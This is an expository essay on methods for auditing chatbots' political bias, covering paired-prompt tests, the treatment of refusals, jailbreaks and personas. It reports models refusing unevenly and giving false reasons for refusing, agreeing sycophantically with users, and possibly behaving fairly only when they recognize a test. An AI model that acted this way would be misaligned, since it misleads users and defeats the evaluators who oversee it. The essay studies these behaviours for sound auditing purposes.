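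Two graders with a kappa of about 0.55 can give a chatbot the same score while disagreeing about more than half of the pairs that either marked as uneven. Suppose each grader marks 10 of 100 pairs as uneven, giving the chatbot a score of 90 percent. By chance they would agree on 82 percent of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 92 percent, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. They would then both mark the same six pairs as uneven, and each would mark four that the other passed, so they would disagree on 8 of the 14 pairs that either marked.

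In an appendix, Anthropic describes some of the pairs that GPT-5 passed and Claude failed. In some, one reply was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. In others, both replies were helpful but one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, so its score of 66 percent partly reflects Claude's stricter reading of the instructions.

Claude's reading seems closer to the test's purpose, since a user who gets a vague reply is treated worse than one who gets a good essay. But agreement between two language models can't establish that either is right, because they were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes about which arguments sound reasonable.

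### Five wordings for each topic

OpenAI's evaluation combines the two designs. For each of its 100 topics, it includes a neutral question, plus a mild and a charged question from both the liberal and the conservative side. The slant hints at the user's politics, but it also changes the question. On the southern border, for example, the mildly liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, and the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border. A fair chatbot would explain conservatives' motives in answer to the first and discuss the effects of a policy in answer to the second.

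Since these replies should differ, the grader scores each one against written standards rather than against its counterpart. It checks for the five forms of bias that OpenAI identified and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The worst scores OpenAI reports for its older models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and it says its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The scores aren't percentages of biased replies, and even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

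OpenAI describes the charged questions as adversarial, though they aren't jailbreaks. When these questions did produce bias, the chatbot usually expressed personal opinions, covered the issue one-sidedly or used language that amplified the user's anger.

Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. This may be because the models were more easily swayed by liberal anger than by conservative anger, or because OpenAI's liberal questions were angrier. If the questions were angrier, a model with no political lean could have produced the same result. OpenAI reports no check that the liberal and conservative questions were equally charged. It could ask people from both parties to rate how heated each question is, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the names in their study on the public, and then compare liberal and conservative questions with similar ratings.

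OpenAI also left web search out of the evaluation. Search is a likely source of slant, since Grok's voting recommendations in the Convovo test seemed to depend heavily on what it found online.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mainly targets certain behaviors, such as ChatGPT acting as if it had political opinions. OpenAI would reply that the list of behaviors is its working definition. Such a list is a reasonable basis for a test, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. To penalize one-sided coverage, the grader needs a standard for which other views deserve space, and that standard comes from OpenAI's own guidelines. OpenAI has published only sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so its test is harder for outsiders to repeat than Anthropic's.

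### Letting the chatbot choose the angle

In Paired Prompts, the user tells the chatbot which side to support. A chatbot could argue equally well for both sides when told to and still favor one when the user leaves the choice open. For example, someone who asks for a blog post about rent control without specifying a position may get an argument for one side.

IssueBench, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2025, tests chatbots for political bias. It combines three framings (neutral, favorable and unfavorable) with about 3,900 templates, such as a request for a blog post, and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots, making 2.49 million prompts. The neutral prompts show which position a model takes when the user hasn't chosen one. The researchers found that models often favored one side of an issue, and that different companies' models had very similar biases. On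 the subset of issues they compared with public opinion, every model was closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones.

This is better evidence about default behavior than a political quiz because the prompts resemble what people actually ask for, and it doesn't rely on a forced choice. But without a matched reply for comparison, the researchers need another standard for what counts as biased. A good chatbot should write a one-sided text about whether vaccines cause autism. Being closer to one party's voters isn't necessarily a fault either, since those voters may have the facts right on some issues.

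In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge which way 24 models leaned in their answers to 30 political questions. People saw pairs of answers from different models to the same question, so the study compared models rather than testing how one model treats two sides. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

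The Democrats' judgments are the most informative, because people who share a chatbot's politics have less reason to complain of slant. But perceived slant isn't necessarily unfair, since an accurate answer can seem slanted to readers in both parties if they associate its conclusion with one side.

A chatbot can do well on Paired Prompts and still get more approval from people on the liberal side of an issue, as Claude did in Stray and colleagues' study. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request might use liberal terms or emphasis when it answers an open question.

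### When equal treatment misleads

Equal help is a fair standard when people disagree mainly about values. On factual questions, it can reward false balance, the presentation of a weak case as equal to a well-supported one. Some Paired Prompts requests ask what research supports a position. If most of the research points one way, a chatbot that describes it accurately will give one user better evidence than the other, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven. The chatbot could improve its score by padding the weak case or leaving evidence out of the strong one.

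Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every subject and to represent multiple perspectives where experts or the public haven't reached a consensus, but its test gives every pair the same weight, whether the request is for a funny story or a review of the evidence. A score of 98 percent could mean that Anthropic picked topics with respectable evidence on both sides, that the grader is more lenient when one side has less evidence, or that the model makes weak cases look stronger than they are. Separate scores for requests for evidence and requests for advocacy would be more informative, because a user who asks for the best case for a position already knows that it will be one-sided.

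The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* rejects equal outcomes as a standard for persuasion. It argues that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to avoid repeating good arguments. If conversations with a chatbot move voters toward Joe Biden, that alone isn't evidence of bias. The shift may be legitimate if sound arguments caused it, or manipulative if the chatbot left out important facts or perspectives.

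This is a better account of fairness than requiring every conversation to leave voters' opinions unchanged, but it is harder to test. An auditor can measure a shift in opinion with a survey, but to decide whether the chatbot left out something important, the auditor must judge what matters on the issue, and partisans often disagree about that.

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is impossible and proposes ways to approximate it. Even if that is right, many unequal responses are easy to recognize without a complete theory of neutrality, such as when a chatbot writes a funny story for one side and a lecture for the other.

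For factual topics, an auditor could match pairs by the strength of the evidence instead of by opposite positions. One question might be about the human causes of global warming, which many conservatives doubt, and another about the safety record of nuclear power compared with coal, which many environmentalists have doubted. A fair chatbot should state both findings equally plainly. Hedging only one would be evidence of bias, and the test would not reward false balance. Choosing the pairs takes expert judgment, and critics could dispute the choices, but anyone could inspect the list of facts.

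### Equal help from a chatbot with a favorite

A chatbot can help both sides equally and still pick the same side whenever someone forces it to choose. Paired Prompts would not detect that preference, because its grader compares how helpful the two replies are and doesn't count which side the model supports, even when the prompts ask for an opinion. GPT-6.1 Sol showed such a preference in the Convovo test, where it chose Democrats almost every time it named a major-party candidate.

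How much this matters depends partly on how often people ask chatbots to choose. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week before the election. Among US conversations in the Claude app, about 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, or roughly one in 50 of the election conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for. Users more often asked where candidates stood on an issue, so an audit of how Claude describes those positions would cover many more conversations than an audit of its voting recommendations.

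Elections became a larger part of Claude's use as the 2026 US midterms approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of US conversations in the app touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting. Most people still wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Voters often know little about these contests, so a chatbot's preference could have more influence there than in a Senate race. Paired Prompts was built around national issues such as abortion and police reform, so it reveals little about how a chatbot would handle a choice between two county judges.

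## Whether a refusal hides an answer or is the answer

Auditors disagree about what to do when a chatbot declines a political question. Many who use jailbreaks treat the refusal as missing data, like a survey question left blank. They assume the model has an answer and look for a prompt that will recover it. Their critics treat the refusal as the result. They argue that a user who asks the question gets a refusal, so an auditor who substitutes another answer is no longer describing what the chatbot does.

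Whether a refusal hides an answer can depend on its cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked chatbots about political figures, separates error messages and canned replies from refusals generated by the model itself. If a filter blocks a reply that the model has already generated, the refusal hides an answer. But some of the models' own refusals only meant that they lacked information about the politician, so there was no opinion for a prompt to recover. Refusals of opinion questions are harder to interpret because they don't show what the model would have said without its training to decline.

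### What 60 refusals do to a score

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer. The model gives 30 left-wing answers and 10 right-wing ones, and declines the other 60. The auditor calculates a score by subtracting the number of right-wing answers from the number of left-wing ones and dividing by the number of questions she counts, so +1 means always left and −1 always right. The score depends on how she treats the refusals.

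| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Score | What it assumes about the missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | +0.50 | They would have split three to one, like the others |
| Count them as neutral | +0.20 | They would have split evenly |
| Allow any answer | −0.40 to +0.80 | Nothing |

The +0.50 accurately describes the 40 answers. Extending it to all 100 questions assumes that the answers are missing at random, meaning that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. It is especially doubtful here, because developers train models to decline the most divisive questions, and the answers to those may not split the way the others do.

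Dropping questions that models refuse can remove the ones an auditor most wants answered. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' values with those of Europeans in a large social survey, and dropped any question that at least one model refused completely. This removed a question about respondents' left-right position and another about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Human respondents had declined those two more than any others.

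The +0.20 fairly summarizes the replies a user would get, provided that a refusal favors neither side. It works less well as a measure of the model's lean, because it changes whenever the model becomes more willing to answer. If a later version answered 80 questions and still split them three to one, its score would double to +0.40, although its answers leaned no further left. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* reports that some leading models did become more open between February 2024 and April 2025.

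The range in the last row comes from the two extreme cases. If all 60 missing answers were right-wing, the score would be (30 − 70) / 100 = −0.40. If all were left-wing, it would be (90 − 10) / 100 = +0.80. Economists call these worst-case bounds, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes them as the widest range consistent with the data. Manski derives them from a simple identity. The overall share of left-wing answers must lie between

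P(left | answered) × P(answered) = 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30

and that figure plus P(declined), which is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90. The width of this range always equals the share of missing answers. The slant score runs from −1 to +1 instead of from 0 to 1, so its range is twice as wide. Asking 10,000 questions wouldn't narrow the range if the model still declined 60 percent of them.

Many researchers find such bounds too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach in 1954 and later dismissed it for that reason. In the example, the bounds don't show which way the model leans. Manski would reply that the data don't show it either, and that an auditor who wants a narrower range should state her assumptions. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions can narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible.

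Assuming a range for the missing answers is easier to defend than guessing a single value. The auditor could assume that the declined questions would have split no more than three to one in either direction. They would then add between −30 and +30 to the count, giving a score between −0.10 and +0.50. She could also report that 40 of the 60 missing answers would have to be right-wing to cancel the lean, and let readers judge whether that is likely.

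The problem nearly disappears when refusals are rare. When *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested models for even-handedness, GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent of requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3 percent. With 3 percent of answers missing, the bounds on a slant score would be only 0.06 apart.

### Filling the gap with a jailbreak

Now suppose the auditor asks the same 100 questions with a jailbreak. The model gives 70 left-wing answers and 25 right-wing ones, for a score of +0.47. With only five answers missing, the worst-case bounds run from +0.40 to +0.50. The answers hidden by the refusals seem to have the same lean as those the model gave without the jailbreak.

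A jailbreak can reveal the answer behind a refusal only if it removes the refusal without changing the answer. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, forcing models to choose an option changed how they responded, and a jailbreak usually changes the prompt even more.

The auditor can check part of this assumption with the 40 questions that the model answered under both prompts. She needs to compare the answers question by question, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. If ten left-wing answers became right-wing and ten right-wing answers became left-wing, the jailbreak would have changed half of the answers but left the split at 30 to 10. She also needs to repeat the plain questions, since some answers change by chance. If three of the 40 answers change between two plain runs and four change under the jailbreak, there is little sign that the jailbreak affects them. If 15 change under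 the jailbreak, she shouldn't use it to fill in the answers that the model refused to give.

Even a perfect match would cover only questions that the model was willing to answer. The model may have a strong lean on those and none on the other 60, so the jailbreak or one of the model's habits could determine the new answers. Barmettler found such a habit in two models, which voted no on 83 to 94 percent of Swiss referenda, at similar rates whether "no" was the progressive or the conservative position. On a different set of questions, this habit could easily look like a political lean.

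For questions that a model declines only some of the time, an auditor could compare the jailbreak's answers with those the model gives without it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three simulated users discussed each of 38 topics with a model. When they asked directly for its opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 34 of 114 conversations (29.8 percent). But it refused all three users on only three topics, so about 25 of the 34 refusals concerned topics on which it had answered another user. If the jailbreak's answers matched the ones given without it, the jailbreak would be more credible for questions the model sometimes declines, though still untested for those it always declines.

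Some auditors keep the plain answers and use the jailbreak only to fill the gaps, as Yang and colleagues did. The combined score can differ from the score under either prompt alone. Suppose the jailbreak changed the 40 shared answers to 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing. Since the full jailbreak run had 70 left-wing answers and 25 right-wing ones, the other 55 questions must have had 50 left-wing answers and five right-wing ones. Combining those 55 with the 40 plain answers gives 80 left-wing answers and 15 right-wing ones. That is a score of +0.68, compared with +0.50 for the plain prompt and +0.47 for the jailbreak.

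Users wouldn't encounter that mixture of plain and jailbroken answers either, unless they asked every question plainly and then jailbroke each refusal. Someone who asks plainly gets 40 answers and 60 refusals, while someone who uses the jailbreak throughout gets jailbroken answers to every question. Reporting the two runs separately avoids the problem and shows how much of the result depends on the jailbreak.

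### When refusals favor one side

An auditor can also find bias in the refusals without recovering any missing answers. Suppose she replaces the 100 questions with 50 requests for help with left-wing causes and 50 mirrored requests for right-wing ones, and the model again declines 60. Declining 30 on each side would be equal treatment, but if the model declines 20 left-wing requests and 40 right-wing ones, it refuses right-wing requests twice as often.

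The overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a refusal hides an answer or is the answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used paired prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused in 21.1 percent of responses and Qwen3.5-122B in 22.2 percent, but GPT-OSS refused just one prompt of a pair in 3.8 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for Qwen. Some of this uneven treatment may have little to do with favoring a country. Qwen also often rejected the premise of one version and not the other, perhaps because one hypothetical seemed less plausible. The paper points out that the user who asks about the rejected version still gets a different analysis.

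The most widely reported study of unequal refusals is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from six companies, including Meta. Its prompts included requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not.

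The models refused 34 percent of direct requests, made without a jailbreak, about restrictive places and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. The same models refused to give opinions 41 percent of the time for both groups, so they weren't more cautious about every request that mentioned a restrictive country. The gap varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places and 16 percent of those about permissive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 24 and 23 percent, and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

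Comparing requests also showed that a refusal can give a false explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, and in one reply it said it couldn't critique him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. An auditor who read only the refusals might have believed that Claude treated all political leaders the same way.

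The cause of the gap is less clear, and the Oversight Board doesn't claim to know it. Speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent of those about other places with permissive speech laws. Safety could justify some refusals, since every flyer was for a protest in the country concerned, where carrying it might be dangerous. The Board worries that models would also fail protesters in Brisbane who want to criticize China, but it didn't test a protest in Australia. Refusing a limerick is harder to defend on safety grounds, although the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

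In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used more closely matched requests, which all sought help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Models from four Chinese companies refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. For American models, the figures were 22.9, 0 and 0.3 percent. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, supplied a plan when asked to help organize a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

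The researchers also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organizing other people. Organizing people raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for opposing the government. Even for pro-government activities, the rate rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent when the user wanted to organize others. An auditor who compared only requests for and against the government would have missed the larger effect.

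All of these results depend on what counts as a refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often avoided helping but did not openly refuse, for example by adding heavy qualifications. These deflections made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting only explicit refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. Timoneda avoids a similar error by counting a reply that takes no position as a refusal, even if it discusses the issue at length.

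An answer can also be less useful than a refusal. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent and DeepSeek 36 percent, while no model from outside China refused more than 3 percent. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average. One of these models described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist, which an audit that counted only refusals would record as a successful answer.

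Refusals can differ between users as well as between topics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the people asking. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race and by 13 with the user's ideology. The researchers recorded these differences before rerunning the refused prompts to get answers, so the refusals were not lost when answers replaced them. Refusals can also differ by language. Timoneda cites an earlier finding that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. A Russian speaker who got a refusal could not have known from it that the same question worked in English.

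### When a model refuses nearly everything

If the model in the example declined all 100 questions, counting refusals as neutral would give a perfect score of zero. Scoring only the answers would be impossible, and the worst-case bounds would run from −1 to +1. Mirrored requests wouldn't help, because the model would refuse both sides equally. A developer could therefore pass a test of stated opinions by training its chatbot to decline every political question. Developers' own tests discourage this by scoring refusals separately, but a refusal score doesn't show whether the chatbot leans.

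Refusing everyone may be a fair policy, but a model that does so may still be able to take sides. In Timoneda's experiment, Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion for nearly every user. When users revealed how they felt about pineapple on pizza, all six systems, including Gemma, moved toward the user's view. Gemma's refusals on abortion therefore look like a policy rather than an inability to take sides, but agreeing with users about pizza doesn't show that it has a hidden opinion on abortion.

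To learn more about a model that refuses, an auditor has to press it or give it a different task. In preliminary results from Liu and colleagues, a jailbreak that automatically searched for new wordings got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5 percent of the requests they had initially refused in English. This shows that the models could do what they had declined to do. But Claude and Gemini resisted the search much better, and a model's refusal rate had essentially no relation to how well it resisted. A jailbreak therefore leaves more requests unanswered for some models than for others, so comparing their scores could mean comparing answers to different questions.

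Auditors can get information from a model indirectly by giving it a task it is more willing to accept. Liu and colleagues had the Chinese models classify requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that never declined this task correctly distinguished political criticism from organizing 95.2 percent of the time. Yet in the main experiment, the Chinese models had refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone, so confusion between the two can't easily explain the refusals. The fourth model, Doubao, declined 62 of the 432 classification tasks, which shows that even an indirect task can leave some answers missing. Classification also tests only what a model can recognize, so it doesn't show which side the model favors.

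Arguing with a model comes closer to revealing a political lean. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, refusals fell to 1 percent or less for every model when users made arguments instead of asking for an opinion. But models often agreed with whoever was arguing, so an auditor would have to argue each side in separate conversations and compare how much the model conceded. Essay requests, such as those in PRISM, avoid this problem because the user doesn't argue for anything.

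A jailbreak works better when the auditor needs to see the kind of material a model withheld, as Motoki and colleagues did with the refused images. Indirect tasks such as essays are usually better for measuring political lean, because they are closer to ordinary use and harder for a developer to evade. A chatbot can decline to name its favorite candidate and remain mostly useful, but it would be much less useful if it refused every essay, summary and argument about politics.

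## Whether a persona reveals a disposition

When a jailbreak or an assigned persona gets a political answer from a chatbot, auditors disagree about whether the answer reflects the model's own political lean. Some think it does, and that training had kept the model from showing it. Others think the prompt introduced a character with political views and the model played that role. Auditors can't tell which explanation is right from the transcript, because the model could write exactly the same words in either case.

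### Masks and mimics

Philosophers have worked on a general form of this problem. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to shatter when dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that no actual behavior seems necessary for an object to have a disposition. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, and a chatbot could likewise lean left for years without anyone asking the question that would show it.

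Dropping a glass to test whether it is fragile can mislead in both directions. A mask stops a real tendency from showing. A fragile glass wrapped in foam survives the fall but is just as fragile as before. Turyn (2026) argues in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that manipulation can likewise keep a person's rational abilities from showing as they otherwise would. A mimic produces the sign of a tendency that isn't there. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a man who hates Styrofoam so much that he comes and tears apart any Styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish ends up in pieces every time, even though it isn't fragile.

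People who use jailbreaks assume that refusal training hides a political leaning the model already has, and that a jailbreak only reveals it. Their critics suspect that the jailbreak itself produces the partisan answer. The auditor gets a partisan answer in both cases, so the answer alone can't show whether the model had the leaning.

Lewis also described a harder case, the finkish disposition. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* defines this as a disposition that disappears in just the circumstances that would normally bring it out, as when a sorcerer protects a fragile glass by changing it the moment someone strikes it. A chatbot would be finkish if it leaned one way in ordinary use but became even-handed whenever it recognized a test. Vohra and Ravikiran's models usually recognized an undisguised test of fairness, so this is possible. A jailbreak that also looked like a test wouldn't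 reveal such a model's lean.

### The model and its characters

Anyone who speaks of "the model's own lean" assumes that a single speaker gives all the answers. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue against this assumption. A language model has learned to continue text by people of every kind, so at the start of a conversation it could play any of many characters, and each exchange rules some of them out. The paper compares the model to an improvising performer and illustrates the point with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions would choose an object first, but the model doesn't. If the user has it answer the last question again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

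If political opinions work the same way, a jailbreak only changes which character the model plays, and can't uncover an opinion behind a polite refusal because the model has no fixed one.

A character can still have stable politics. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users deal with the same character from one conversation to the next. An auditor of default behavior wants to know the Assistant's politics, but a prompt that tells the model to be a loyal Republican replaces the Assistant with a different character.

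However, the model does not always stay in the Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this character to a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Deliberate prompting can move the model away from the Assistant end of that direction, and so can some natural conversations. A jailbroken answer may therefore come from a different character, but ordinary users sometimes get answers from different characters too.

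Mantas Mazeika and colleagues defended a rival view in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They argue that large models have preferences of their own, which become more coherent as models become more capable. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted the choices to a formula:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is the average value the model assigns to an outcome, and σ is how much that value varies from one choice to the next. The formula fits well when the choices are consistent, so that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C. It fitted the choices of more capable models better, and on policy questions the models' preferences clustered on the political left.

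Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which tested survey-style measurements of models' cultural values. The results changed with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others, and models behaved erratically when the researchers prompted them to take a culture's perspective.

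These findings conflict less than they seem to. Averaging many choices can reveal a stable preference even when individual answers vary, but changing the format can still shift the average. Faulborn and colleagues found roughly this pattern in political surveys, where a modest left lean survived most changes of wording but one rating format shifted the scores a lot. Coherent choices also don't refute the role-play view, since a well-written character would choose coherently too.

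### Why one persona prompt can't isolate the lean

An auditor can leave the question of who is speaking open and treat each score as a sum:

answer = lean + push + noise, or aᵢ = L + pᵢ + εᵢ

Each score, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), is the sum of the model's lean L, the push pᵢ from prompt i, and chance variation εᵢ. Repeating a prompt averages out the chance variation but not the push. A thousand runs with one persona would therefore give a very precise estimate of L + pᵢ, but wouldn't show how much of it is lean and how much is push.

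Mirrored personas look like the solution. Suppose the model scores +0.7 as a right-wing voter and −0.3 as a left-wing voter, for an average of +0.2. With the noise averaged out,

(a_right + a_left) / 2 = L + (p_right + p_left) / 2

The average equals the lean only if the two pushes are equal and opposite, so that the last term is zero. Nothing in the two scores shows whether they are. A model that leans left, one that leans right and one with no lean could all produce the same result:

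| Lean | Push from right-wing persona | Push from left-wing persona | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.7 and −0.3 |
| 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 and −0.3 |
| +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 and −0.3 |

The auditor uses personas because the model refused the plain question, so she can't compare the two answers to separate the persona's effect from the model's lean, even though this is where the comparison matters most. If the model did answer, and the plain question didn't itself push it toward a particular answer, the comparison would work. But the plain answer would then already equal the lean, apart from noise, and she wouldn't need personas.

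A plain question may also push a model toward certain answers. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the answer Democrats favor 75 percent of the time when the prompt gave no information about that person, 87 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and 19 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. In a separate test, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of the likely asker were of a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The expectations models state may not match what drives their answers, but an auditor who calls the plain question neutral is making an assumption.

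### When the persona replaces the lean

Simple addition probably fails for strong personas. A model that plays a Marxist well should give a Marxist's answers whether its own lean is left, right or absent. A better formula for this case is a weighted average,

a = (1 − w)L + wT

where T is the position of the character and w is how far the character has taken over, from 0 to 1. If two characters hold exactly opposite positions, averaging their scores leaves (1 − w)L. A perfect actor, with w equal to 1, would average zero regardless of its lean.

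Debevc and colleagues report scores for Gemma 3 12B on the Political Compass Test's economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The model scored −2.73 without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire. The two persona scores average −0.24, so an auditor who relied on them would have called the model centrist. If −2.73 is the model's lean and the two personas are true opposites, the average retains only about 9 percent of that lean.

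The same study suggests that this problem gets worse as models improve. Larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models separated the personas more clearly than smaller ones did, and detailed character descriptions pushed the larger models further toward the extremes. Persona prompts therefore reveal less about the dispositions of models that follow them more closely.

Consistent answers under a persona don't establish that the model has a disposition. The larger Gemma models' scores varied less across wordings, languages and answer formats when the models played extreme characters. A disposition has to persist across characters as well as wordings, because an auditor who tested only different wordings could mistake a Marxist character's consistency for the model's.

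Noise is a problem even without a persona. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language alone typically moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and they conclude that a single run of the test doesn't reliably measure a model's position. If an auditor compares one run as a conservative with one run as a liberal, the difference in scores includes the noise in both runs as well as the effects of the two personas.

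### Personas that pull unequally

The largest experiment on personas shows that the assumption of equal pushes can fail badly. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle and colleagues had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, among them a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They then repeated the test twice, once with the label "left-libertarian" added to every description and once with "right-authoritarian".

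Before the researchers added the labels, most answers from every model fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. A second collection of 20,000 invented Americans gave similar results. This is fair evidence of a disposition, because a lean that appears across thousands of different personas probably doesn't come from any one of them. It could still come from the collection as a whole, if the kinds of people in it tend to hold left-libertarian views.

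The table gives the average shift each label produced. Positive numbers mean a move to the right on the economic scale and toward authoritarian positions on the social one.

| Model | Economic, left-libertarian label | Economic, right-authoritarian label | Social, left-libertarian label | Social, right-authoritarian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | +1.42 | −1.25 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | +1.82 | −1.09 | +1.83 |
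| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | +1.59 | −0.40 | +1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | +4.52 | −0.95 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | +4.67 | −1.90 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | +5.20 | −1.89 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | +5.55 | −2.35 | +6.88 |

For the four largest shifts on the economic scale, the right-wing label moved the score at least three times as far as the left-wing one. For three of the small models, both labels moved the score to the right. Averaging the mirrored runs of Qwen2.5 7B would place it 2.2 points to the right of its position without the labels. Perhaps the small models associated "libertarian" with free markets, as many Americans do. If so, the labels were not opposites for these models, even though they were on the researchers' chart.

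Unequal shifts can be a sign of a political lean. A model that starts on the left is further from a right-authoritarian position than from a left-libertarian one, so it should move more under the right-authoritarian label. Under the weighted-average formula, Qwen2.5 72B's two economic shifts would imply a starting point at least 1.9 points left of center. That calculation again assumes that the two characters are mirror images, so it replaces one unverified assumption with another.

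Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar imbalance when they changed the asker's politics but not the model's role. On their main measure, the conservative asker moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one. Without information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That range rose to 85 to 93 percent with the progressive asker and fell to 14 to 43 percent with the conservative one. Averaging the results for the two askers would make every model look further right than its plain answers did, because even the highest figures, 93 and 43 percent, average 68 percent. But in OpenAI's evaluation, charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction.

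### Personas with no politics

A placebo persona is a character with no political content, such as someone who collects stamps. It shows how much a model's answers change merely because the prompt assigned a character. If the stamp collector persona changes the answers as much as a conservative persona does, the conservative persona's politics probably had little to do with the change.

Placebo personas can expose an artifact, but they can't measure the chatbot's lean. Let L be the lean, g the effect of having any persona at all, and p the political effect of the partisan persona. The partisan persona yields L + g + p and the placebo yields L + g. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only p, because L cancels along with g.

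Törnberg and Schimmel tested their 30 most partisan questions with placebo personas, which described the asker without stating any politics. Compared with a plain prompt, introducing the asker as a student doing civics homework moved answers by 0.01 on their scale, and introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved them about 0.03 to the right. Introducing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them 0.47, so that effect came from the stated politics and not from having an introduction at all.

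Finding a truly neutral character is hard. When Bernardelle and colleagues grouped their invented people by theme, the characters connected with history answered further left than average and those connected with business further right. The researchers had given neither group a political label, though some of the original descriptions did mention politics. An auditor should still use many placebos, because a single character, such as a historian, could shift the answers left or right.

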